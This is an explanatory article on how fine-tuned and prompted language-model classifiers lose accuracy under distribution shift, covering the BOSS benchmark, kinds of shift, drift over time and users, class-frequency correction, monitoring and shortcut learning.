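# Distribution shift and adversarial examples in fine-tuned language models

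## Fine-tuned models, prompted models and the kinds of distribution shift

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or next words. Much of the practical use of language models is in classifying text, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, whether a comment is abusive, or which department should handle a customer's message. Since about 2018, developers have usually built classifiers by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples of one task. The resulting classifier often does very well on new examples from the same source. However, it can lose much of its accuracy under distribution shift, which is any difference between the texts and labels in the training data and those encountered in use.

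A fine-tuned classifier can lose much of its accuracy on a different kind of text. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a pretrained text-to-text model, to classify sentiment using 30,000 Amazon product reviews labelled negative (one star), neutral (three stars) or positive (five stars). The classifier was right 90.9% of the time on other Amazon reviews but 49.9% of the time on tweets. Random guessing among three equally common classes would give 33%. The tweets were shorter, averaging about 19 words compared with about 72 for the training reviews, but a person would consider the task the same.

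Researchers still use this kind of transfer as a test. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) moves classifiers from movie reviews to tweets. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) starts from movie reviews and tests on tweets, product reviews, business reviews and financial news.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining comes first and needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT by picking 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, blanking out most of them, and training the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). To fill the blanks well, the network has to represent a good deal about grammar, topic and tone, which it does with a vector of numbers for each position in the text.

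Fine-tuning starts from those weights. Developers collect n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), choose a loss ℓ that is large when a prediction is bad, and adjust the weights θ to reduce the average:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is the empirical risk. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each of their main classification tasks, and any of their results can be reproduced in at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips. The empirical risk depends only on the n examples, so training favors any pattern that lowers the loss on reviews, whether or not it holds elsewhere.

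The model also needs a way to output a label. Devlin and colleagues added an output layer with one row of weights per class. The layer multiplies each row by the vector that the network computes for a special marker at the start of the text. For three classes, this adds 2,304 randomly initialized parameters to the 110 million pretrained ones in the smaller BERT model, and training updates all of them together.

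The alternative is to use the model's own word predictions. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, appended "It was ___." to each review and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank:

P(positive | x) = exp(w_great · h) / [exp(w_great · h) + exp(w_terrible · h)]

Here h is the network's vector at the blank and each w is the pretrained vector for a word, so the method adds no new weights. With 16 training examples per class, it reached 92.7% accuracy on sentences from movie reviews, against 81.4% with a new output layer. When Gao and colleagues swapped the words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy fell to 83.2%. Most of the advantage therefore came from what the model had learned about the two words in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues also used hand-written templates for their Amazon classifier.

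Prompting does not change a model's weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and gave it each task as text. In zero-shot prompting, the input contains an instruction ("Is this tweet positive, neutral or negative?") and the tweet. In-context learning adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose input could hold 2,048 word pieces. These examples affect the answer only while they are in the input, whereas training a classifier on 30,000 reviews changes its weights and so affects every later prediction. One reason Brown and colleagues gave for preferring prompting was the cost of collecting labelled data. They also suggested that a model never fitted to a narrow dataset may generalise better.

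Worked examples in the prompt do not always help. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall and weights all classes equally. Adding examples raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 91.8 to 94.4 on movie-review sentences but lowered it from 91.4 to 90.6 on sorting news by topic.

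### What held-out accuracy estimates

Developers normally judge a classifier by splitting their labelled data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest. The method assumes that the held-out examples and the texts the classifier is later used on are independent draws from the same distribution. If they are, accuracy on the held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use, and the error of the estimate shrinks as the held-out sample grows.

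The Amazon test set contained 38,905 reviews, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, so the 90.9% figure is accurate to within roughly 0.3 points for reviews of that kind. The figure for tweets was 41 points lower. A larger held-out sample would not have revealed this drop, because a random split draws the training and test data from the same distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues make the same point in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). They note that a random split is enough to measure performance on the original distribution, but to test any other distribution, evaluators must choose which difference to test and find data that contain it.

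Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the two quantities as expectations of the same loss:

L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_id

L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_ood

P_id is the in-distribution (ID) source, which also produced the fine-tuning data, and P_ood is a different, out-of-distribution (OOD) source. The expected losses under these distributions are the ID risk and the OOD risk. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is one minus accuracy. The Amazon classifier then has an ID risk of 0.09 and an OOD risk on tweets of 0.50, and the difference of 0.41 is its generalisation gap. Fine-tuning lowers an estimate of the ID risk, but it lowers the OOD risk only to the extent that the same predictions give low loss on both distributions.

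"Out-of-distribution" describes where the data came from and does not imply that a model will fail on it. The same classifier scored 92.7% on long movie reviews from IMDb, a dataset that has no neutral class and so leaves out the hardest middle cases. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift, describes the opposite extreme, a two-class task in which the new distribution reverses every label. Any classifier that does well before the change must do badly after it. No training method can therefore protect against all shifts, so a useful analysis has to specify what stays the same.

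### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of seeing a text x together with a label y factors in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the shifts:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is the distribution of input texts, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given text. P(y) is the frequency of each label, and P(x | y) is the distribution of texts with a given label. Each of the standard shifts changes one factor in one of these pairs and keeps the other fixed.

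In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen appliances might be applied to reviews of headphones. The headphone reviews use different words, but any given sentence would have the same label in either set. The textbook correction weights each training example by how much more common it is in the new data than in the old. This works only if the training set includes texts like the new ones. It would help little if the training set were product reviews and the new data were tweets, because few product reviews resemble tweets.

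Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, after a faulty batch of a product ships, negative reviews might rise from a tenth of all reviews to half, while the language of negative and positive reviews stays the same. This can change the best prediction for an ambiguous text. Suppose "it's fine, I suppose" is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. If a tenth of all reviews are negative, a review with that phrase is negative with probability 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, so the better guess is positive. If half are negative, the probability is 2/3, and the better guess is negative. Yuan and colleagues used equal numbers of each class in both their training reviews and their tweets, so label shift cannot explain the poor result on tweets.

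Concept shift changes P(y | x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "It doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Training a classifier on more software reviews would only make it more certain of the wrong answer for the mascara review. Adding context helps, because if the input also names the product, each input has one right label again. Sometimes the context is hard to get. According to the 2021 thesis, even human annotators struggle to judge whether a sentence containing a slur reclaimed by members of a minority is toxic without knowing who wrote it.

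Terminology varies between papers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for a change in P(y | x). Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that label shift in the sense used here is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift". Tasche also reports the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too simple for common adaptation problems, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other.

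The move from reviews to tweets looks like such a mixture. Topics, length and style all change, which is covariate shift, and the labels may change meaning too. Reviewers choose their own star ratings, and a three-star review often mixes praise with complaint. Tweets have no stars, so someone else has to label them, and a "neutral" tweet may contain no opinion. Domain shift is the general term for a change of text source, and it doesn't specify which of these factors changed. Sub-population shift is a milder variant in which the training data contains all the groups found in use, but in different proportions, as when a shop that sold mostly books starts to sell mostly electronics.

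### Shifted populations, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

Writers on the subject use "out-of-distribution" loosely enough to cover three situations that need different measurements and different remedies.

The tweets come from a different population from the training texts, but the correct label for each is still one of the three that the classifier can produce. The relevant measure is average accuracy over many texts, so one misclassified tweet matters little.

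An unfamiliar input is a single text for which none of the available labels is right. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", neither fits "The parcel arrives on Tuesday". Yuan and colleagues rejected two large review datasets as training sources because a model trained on two classes cannot handle neutral text. Such a model will still return a label, because its output layer divides a total probability of one among the classes it has. The system needs a way to detect unfamiliar text and abstain, since better accuracy on the known classes does not solve the problem.

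An adversarial example starts as a text that the classifier labels correctly. Somebody then edits it, perhaps by changing "terrible" to "terrib1e", so that human readers still understand it the same way and the classifier errs. If A(x) is the set of edits that preserve the meaning of x, the relevant risk is

E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with x′ ranging over A(x) and (x, y) drawn from P_id

The maximum inside the expectation separates this case from a shifted population. An attacker tries many edits and keeps one that works, whereas people who write tweets do not choose their words to defeat a particular classifier. An attacker can therefore rely entirely on a weakness that ordinary users would almost never trigger and that barely affects average accuracy.

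Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat adversarial attacks and OOD generalisation as separate dimensions of robustness, but point out that a model which relies on misleading correlations may be vulnerable on both. Benchmarks often test the two together. Yuan and colleagues' "OOD" sets for sentiment include DynaSent, part of which annotators wrote with a model in the loop to make it difficult. The Amazon classifier scored similarly on DynaSent (47.4%) and tweets (49.9%), although the tweet score measures a change of source and the DynaSent score partly measures deliberate difficulty.

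### Where fine-tuned classifiers remain in use

Prompted models have not replaced fine-tuned models in high-volume work, and developers were still building new fine-tuned models in 2026. Content moderation is the best-documented case. Companies that run chatbots use a guardrail model, a classifier that checks each user prompt and each response against a safety policy, so any delay it adds affects every user. *AdaGuard* (2026) cites strict latency requirements in production as the reason for choosing small models. In its tests, Gemma-4-26B, a general model with no guardrail training, matched the smaller fine-tuned guard with an F1 of about 90, so accuracy alone would not have been a reason to choose the smaller model.

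*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that is 23 to 90 times smaller than the guards it was compared with. It is an encoder, a network that processes the whole text at once and does not generate words. On user prompts, it came within 1.7 F1 points of the best guard in the comparison, with up to 16 times the throughput. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two guards on the same data, a light encoder and a model that writes out its reasoning, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na adds that current moderation benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

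The distinction between fine-tuning and prompting is also less sharp than it was. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports a 3-billion-parameter classifier, fine-tuned for moderation on about 54 million samples, that takes the moderation rule as a question in its input and answers yes or no. An operator can change the rule without retraining, as with a prompted model.

Similar economics apply to intent routing, which sends a customer's message to the right team or program, and to security filters that screen mail for phishing or prompts for hidden commands. These systems have to process everything that arrives, mostly to answer one simple question. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 rates, classifying a million IMDb reviews would cost 12 to 33 dollars with fine-tuned encoders and 843 to 2,120 dollars with prompted GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a service that classifies a million such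 texts a day, the smallest of those differences comes to roughly 300,000 dollars a year. The estimate assumes steady traffic and leaves out the cost of labelling and training, so it overstates the savings from fine-tuning for anyone with only a few thousand texts.

The encoders' speed advantage was less consistent. On short movie-review sentences, their median response times were 98 to 147 milliseconds, compared with 326 to 1,394 for the prompted models. On the longer IMDb reviews, GPT-4o took 345 milliseconds, faster than two of the three encoders, which ran on ordinary processors.

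The accuracy results were also split. The best prompted model led on IMDb by less than two F1 points, the two approaches tied on the short sentences, and the encoders led by about three points on news topics and by half a point on sorting encyclopedia entries. These are all in-distribution scores, because each test set came from the same dataset as the encoders' training texts.

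## How accuracy changes across domains, times and user groups

The fall in accuracy from 90.9% on Amazon reviews to 49.9% on tweets comes from BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and in-distribution testing and three from other sources, which gives fifteen transfers. The tasks are sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) and extractive question answering (marking the words in a passage that answer a question).

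### How BOSS chose its test sets

Yuan and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had picked OOD data too casually. For example, SST and IMDb, a popular pair for sentiment analysis, both consist of movie reviews. For BOSS, they wanted a large and varied training set, test sets that differed in source and content, and shifts that were hard for current models.

For sentiment, they started with seven datasets and chose Amazon for training because it was large and covered 29 product categories. To compare datasets, they used SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors in each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, on a scale where 100 means identical; SST and IMDb scored 84.6. They then tested the Amazon-trained T5-large on all seven datasets.

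| Test set | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Chosen for BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.9 | for training |
| DSC | product reviews, two classes | 86.0 | 95.6 | no |
| DynaSent | sentences, some written to fool a model | 57.3 | 47.4 | yes |
| Yelp | reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | no |
| IMDb | movie reviews, two classes | 36.7 | 92.7 | no |
| SST | sentences from movie reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | yes |
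| SemEval | tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | yes |

Yuan and colleagues took at most one dataset per source. Among the remaining candidates, they preferred those on which the trained model lost the most accuracy.

That preference for hard sets makes the average drop in BOSS larger than the drop on a typical new source. The sentiment classifier averaged 75.0% across all six other sentiment sets, a generalisation gap of 16 points, but 57.5% on the three chosen sets, a gap of 33 points. Inference showed the same pattern. A model trained on the MNLI dataset scored 89.4% in-distribution, 63% on average across all seven candidates and 46% across the chosen three. Choosing hard sets makes sense for a benchmark meant to stay difficult for years, but it makes the BOSS average a poor forecast for an operator who moves a classifier to a new source. The wider averages aren't unbiased estimates either. Two of the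 easy sentiment sets have no neutral class, and one of those consists of Amazon reviews.

### Whether in-distribution gains carry over

Yuan and colleagues next asked whether a classifier that improves on its own distribution also improves on others. They varied the model size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of trainable weights, then plotted OOD against ID scores and found three patterns.

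For sentiment, entity recognition and most of toxicity detection, OOD accuracy rises roughly linearly with ID accuracy, but by less than one point for each point of ID accuracy, so the gap between them grows. On sentiment, the smallest T5 models follow a shallow line and the larger models follow a steeper one that begins at about 85% ID accuracy. Each point of ID accuracy above that level therefore came with a larger gain in OOD accuracy than each point below it.

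In question answering, out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rise slowly at first as in-distribution (ID) scores improve. Beyond a certain point, a small ID gain brings a large OOD gain.

For inference, as accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on the harder sets first fell and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues attribute this V-shaped curve to a shortcut based on words that the two texts share. On ANLI, a set that people wrote to defeat models, accuracy stayed within about five points of the 33% expected from guessing, so the models had little ability on it even after the recovery.

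The transfer to AdvCivil fits none of these patterns. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from the toxicity dataset. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on the altered ones. Choosing the model with the best held-out score is reasonable for most new sources of sentiment text, but it would have picked the wrong model for AdvCivil.

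### Robust training and prompting on BOSS

Special training methods helped little. Yuan and colleagues tried five, including random edits to the training texts, small adversarial changes to the word vectors during training (FreeLB), and an ensemble. FreeLB did best, improving accuracy on more than half of the datasets, but only slightly. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.7% on SST and fell from 49.9% to 47.9% on tweets. The ensemble reached 55.0% on tweets, the highest of any method, but only 50.7% on Amazon. The paper gives T5-base as the model for these tests, yet its baseline scores are the same as those of T5-large, so differences of a point or two mean little. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. A fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion weights, about four times as many as T5-large, scored 50.9% on tweets.

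Prompting made a larger difference. The next table compares the small fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model prompted with a few worked examples from each task's ID dataset. Each OOD score is an average over three datasets. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the other two.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Prompted, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
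| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The prompted model scored lower than the fine-tuned model on all five in-distribution sets but higher on nine of the 15 out-of-distribution sets, including all three for sentiment. It scored lower on every entity recognition set. Its generalisation gap on that task was almost zero because it was as weak on the in-distribution set as on the others, so a small gap doesn't by itself make a model the better choice. LLaMA-7B, a smaller prompted model, did poorly on sentiment too, scoring 42.7% on the tweets, below the fine-tuned classifier.

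The choice of test sets also biases this comparison against the fine-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues picked sets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, and did not use any prompted model's results in the selection. They left out Yelp and IMDb reviews, on which the fine-tuned model scored about 90%, and report no prompted scores for them. Including these reviews would have been fairer and might have made the prompted model's average lead on sentiment much smaller. They also warn of contamination, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

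### Changes over time

BOSS changes the source of the text, and style, topic and labelling change with it. Dated texts allow a narrower test in which the source and task stay the same and only the time of writing changes.

Some classifiers lose accuracy within months. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes one that predicts which questions on the Stack Exchange forums will attract a lot of engagement. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen engaging question above a randomly chosen unengaging one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Random guessing would score 0.5. Retraining every quarter restored much of the loss. This decline is probably near the extreme, because what a forum's users find interesting can change faster than what makes a review negative.

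Models lose accuracy more slowly on product reviews. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, predicted star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. They trained models on all reviews up to a given date and tested them on later ones, measuring squared error in stars with each rating weighted equally. The models that read words in order fitted the training period best, with an error as low as 0.68, but their error rose by up to 0.13 on later reviews. Models that ignored word order had an error of 0.76 in the training period, which rose by 0.08 or 0.09. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the best-fitting models are the least robust. Their averages support a weaker claim, that the best-fitting models lose most of their lead. The word-order models still had slightly lower error on later reviews, about 0.82 compared with 0.84, and fell behind only on reviews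 written long after the training period. All the models were small networks on top of a frozen language model, so error may rise at a different rate with full fine-tuning.

The rate of decline also depends on the task. In Holzinger and Colletti's study, where models classified scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most models lost only about three points of ROC-AUC, starting from 97 or 98 out of 100. A paper's topic is easy to identify from its vocabulary, which the pretrained model already represented.

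Performance can also decline over time on one class but not another. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tests a detector of AI-generated text whose human training samples date from 2010. By 2020 the detector did worse on human writing, while its predictions on AI-generated text barely changed. A school or publisher using such a detector would make more false accusations of AI use as it aged.

Prompted models have a training date too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate small language model on each year of web text from 2013 onwards and tested each one on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

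ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. The remaining excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It was larger when the test text came after the training text, as it always does in deployment, than when it came before.

A higher loss on new text does not always mean lower accuracy on a task. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. Both did worse at citation prediction on more recent scientific papers, but better at question answering on more recent news. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all past years. An operator with a limited labelling budget should therefore spend it on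 recent texts.

### Changes of users and regions

A model's users also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. The models in LENS write free-form answers rather than choose labels, but the question is still how well fine-tuning on one population's texts serves another.

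They kept the English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal parts between April 2023 and May 2024, which they call months
- by user group, according to how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups
- by region, with nine places such as California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo

Seegmiller and Preum used 192 settings, each of which pairs a training population with a different test population. Of these, 64 are for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for regions. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each of the 27 distinct training sets, which makes 81 models.

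They measured the shift with MAUVE, a score that other researchers had designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. The method turns each text into a vector and sorts the vectors into clusters, so that each population becomes a list of cluster frequencies, P and Q. It then blends the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and computes how far each population lies from the blend:

KL(P‖R) = Σₖ P(k) log[P(k) / R(k)], and likewise KL(Q‖R)

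Here k runs over the clusters. The first quantity is large when P has many texts of kinds that are rare in Q, and the second is large in the opposite case. The method converts each quantity to a number between 0 and 1 using exp(−c·KL), where c is a constant, and varies λ to trace a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve, which is near 1 for populations that match and near 0 for populations that hardly overlap. Random samples from the same English prompts scored 0.96.

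Seegmiller and Preum measured the effect on quality by comparing each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test population. Both models answered the same 100 new prompts from that population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
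| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average "loss", is the average of the "lost" column, which gives the share of head-to-head comparisons that the shifted model lost. The figure doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse could lose nearly every comparison. It therefore doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

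Models trained on older data are at a modest disadvantage. Excluding ties, the older model lost 54% of comparisons, against the 50% expected if both models were equally good. Losses tended to increase with the time between the training and test data. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7, won 30% and tied the rest. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and include more instructions about format, perhaps because people had learned what the models could do.

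The results for user groups are harder to explain. User groups differ less than time periods do by MAUVE, yet accuracy falls twice as much. The experimental design may be part of the reason. The oracle for each month also trains on all earlier months, so it shares much of its training distribution with the older model, whereas the data of different user groups do not overlap this way. Better training data in some groups cannot explain the result, because every group serves as both source and target, so any such advantage would cancel out.

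But a win rate of 2% is remarkably low for two copies of one base model with similar training. A judging bias towards the oracle could also produce it. Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to ignore the order of the two answers but do not report swapping them. They also give no loss rate for pairs of models trained on random samples of the same population, which would show how often the judge prefers one of two equivalent models. Without that control, the evidence that users and regions matter is stronger than the evidence for how much they matter. Within the regional results, a smaller shift went with fewer losses. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo, which resembled those from California (MAUVE 0.54), lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts instead of the usual 88%.

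### Changes in class frequency

Regions and languages also differ in how common each class is. *HateDay* (2024) tests hate speech detectors on 240,000 labelled tweets representing a single day on Twitter, 20,000 from each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The amount of hate speech varied considerably between them. Detectors did far worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages.

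Simple arithmetic explains how a detector can look good on a balanced dataset and poor on real traffic even if the language of each class stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hateful texts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). If π is the share of hateful texts, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, called precision, is

precision = 0.95π / [0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)]

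A detector that catches 95% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% when half of all texts are hateful. If only 2% are hateful, then 10,000 texts include 200 hateful ones, and the detector catches 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless texts. Only 190 of the 680 flagged texts are hateful, so precision is about 28%. Accuracy is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this drop in precision. BOSS balances the classes in its main toxicity data, so its scores have the same limitation.

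An operator who knows the new class frequencies can correct for them without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the old probability P_old(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y)π(y), where π(y) is the frequency of class y in the training data. If the frequency becomes q(y) and P(x | y) does not change, the new probability is proportional to P(x | y)q(y). Dividing one by the other removes P(x | y), which nobody knows:

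P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · [q(y)/π(y)] / Σ_y′ P_old(y′ | x) · [q(y′)/π(y′)]

For example, if a detector trained on balanced data gives a text a 90% probability of being hateful, but only 2% of traffic is hateful, the corrected probability is about 16%. The detector would have to output 98% for the corrected probability to reach 50%. The formula assumes that the original probabilities were accurate for the training population and that the distribution of texts within each class has not changed.

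The new frequencies are usually unknown, but the operator can estimate them from the detector's own output. This is the approach of *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020), which combines the rate of each prediction on new data with the detector's known error rates. With two classes, if the detector flags a share r of the traffic, then

q = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

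In the example, r is 6.8% and the formula returns the true 2%. When the class is rare, however, the estimate can be far off after a small change in specificity. If specificity on the new traffic has slipped unnoticed from 95% to 93%, the detector flags 8.8% and the formula gives 4.2%, about twice the true rate. Another standard method, expectation–maximisation, starts from the old class frequencies, uses them to correct every prediction, averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle.

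In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested how much changes in class frequencies hurt current models. They compared a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier with Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that had no training on the task. Jev takes a list of options from the caller and returns a probability for each. The researchers resampled five labelled test sets to change the class frequencies, then measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

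Moderate shifts did little harm on average and affected Jev and DeBERTa about equally. Across 50 shifts, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial news, where the difference was 1.7 points. Across 2,000 random shifts, the difference on financial news was 0.4 points, and it was no more than about one point on any dataset. Individual shifts could do far more harm, and one on hate speech raised the error rate among Jev's more confident answers by 22 points. The average offers an operator limited reassurance because they face one particular shift.

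The correction helped less than one might expect from the formula. Jev has no training frequencies for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on unshifted texts as π. On hate speech, expectation–maximisation then lowered its calibration error under shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating on labelled examples before applying the correction reduced it to 7.1. Most of the error predated the shift, and a formula for changed class frequencies can't remove it. Using the true class frequencies as π increased the error. On financial news it rose from 10.7 to 17.2 points, because Jev predicts "neutral" too rarely even without a shift, and the method treated that bias as a change in class frequencies. These tests were also a best case for the correction, since resampling keeps the texts within each class the same.

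### Monitoring shift in unlabelled traffic

An operator can compute much of this without labels. For example, they can keep a sample of the training texts, draw a sample of traffic each week, and compare the two with MAUVE or a similar score. Comparing two random samples of training texts gives the baseline, as in LENS. Changes in text length, in how often the model predicts each class and in its average confidence are easier to track and sometimes easier to interpret.

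These measures can detect a change in traffic, but they are a poor guide to whether accuracy has changed. In BOSS, DynaSent was more similar to the Amazon reviews than Yelp was, yet the classifier scored 42 points lower on DynaSent. The averages of two sets of vectors can be close even when one set is full of sentences that people wrote to fool a model. A monitor based on that similarity score would have flagged Yelp instead of DynaSent.

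Sometimes the correct labels change while the texts stay the same. This can happen when a platform decides that a certain kind of insult now counts as abuse but people go on writing the same comments. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example in which two populations differ only in how their points are labelled. Even unlimited labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one cannot then show which of two classifiers to use.

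*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the result more generally. For an arbitrary classifier, one can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data only if the old distribution, the new texts and the assumptions about the shift together determine the new P(y | x). Every estimate of accuracy from unlabelled traffic therefore rests on an assumption about the kind of shift. Suppose the share of comments that a detector flags doubles. The operator can't tell from the flag rate alone which of two shifts has occurred. If abuse has become more common but looks the same, the operator should raise all the probabilities with the formula above. If people have moved to topics that attract more abuse, but any given comment is as likely to be abusive as before, the existing probabilities are already right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction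 Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar limit for systems that return a set of possible labels. Without labels from the new population or an assumption about how they depend on the texts, no method can guarantee sets that contain the right label often enough for every class and are still small enough to use.

Operators therefore need some labels from current traffic, and how many depends on what they want to measure. In the example with 2% hateful texts, labelling 400 flagged texts would estimate the 28% precision with a standard error of about two percentage points. Estimating how many hateful texts the detector misses takes many more labels, because only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged texts are hateful. A reviewer would have to read over 900 of them, on average, to find one.

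## How fine-tuned models learn shortcuts from their training data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training examples, so the model can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the task. Researchers call a feature a shortcut, or a spurious correlation, if it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a classifier that relies on it can score well in testing but fail in use.

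### A worked example

Suppose a shop trains a classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative, using equal numbers of each. The shop's phone app asks happy customers for a review and adds the line "Sent from our app". This line appears in 95% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones. The genuine feature, the wording of the review, indicates the correct label 85% of the time. Assume that the wording and the app line are independent among reviews with the same label.

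Let g be +1 if the wording looks positive and −1 if it looks negative. Let s be +1 if the app line is present and −1 if it is absent. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that a review is positive:

log [P(positive | g, s) / P(negative | g, s)] = g · log(0.85/0.15) + s · log(0.95/0.05) = 1.73g + 2.94s

The best classifier for these data predicts "positive" whenever the sum is above zero. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the sum always has the same sign as s, so the prediction always follows the app line. The wording affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 99% when the two features agree and 77% when they disagree.

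The average training loss is 0.42 for the best classifier that uses only the wording, 0.20 for one that uses only the app line, and 0.14 for one that uses both. Training therefore teaches the model something about the wording, but never enough to outweigh the shortcut when the two conflict.

| How often the app line agrees with the label | Accuracy of the best classifier for the training data | Accuracy using the wording alone |
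|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 95% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 20% | 85% |

The second row could arise if the shop started adding the line to every review. The classifier would then call every review positive. The third row could arise if the app began asking mostly unhappy customers for reviews. In that case, the classifier does much worse than guessing.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes almost the same experiment with coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. A digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time and its colour 90%. An ordinary classifier was right on 90% of held-out images, but on only 10% after the researchers reversed the link between colour and label.

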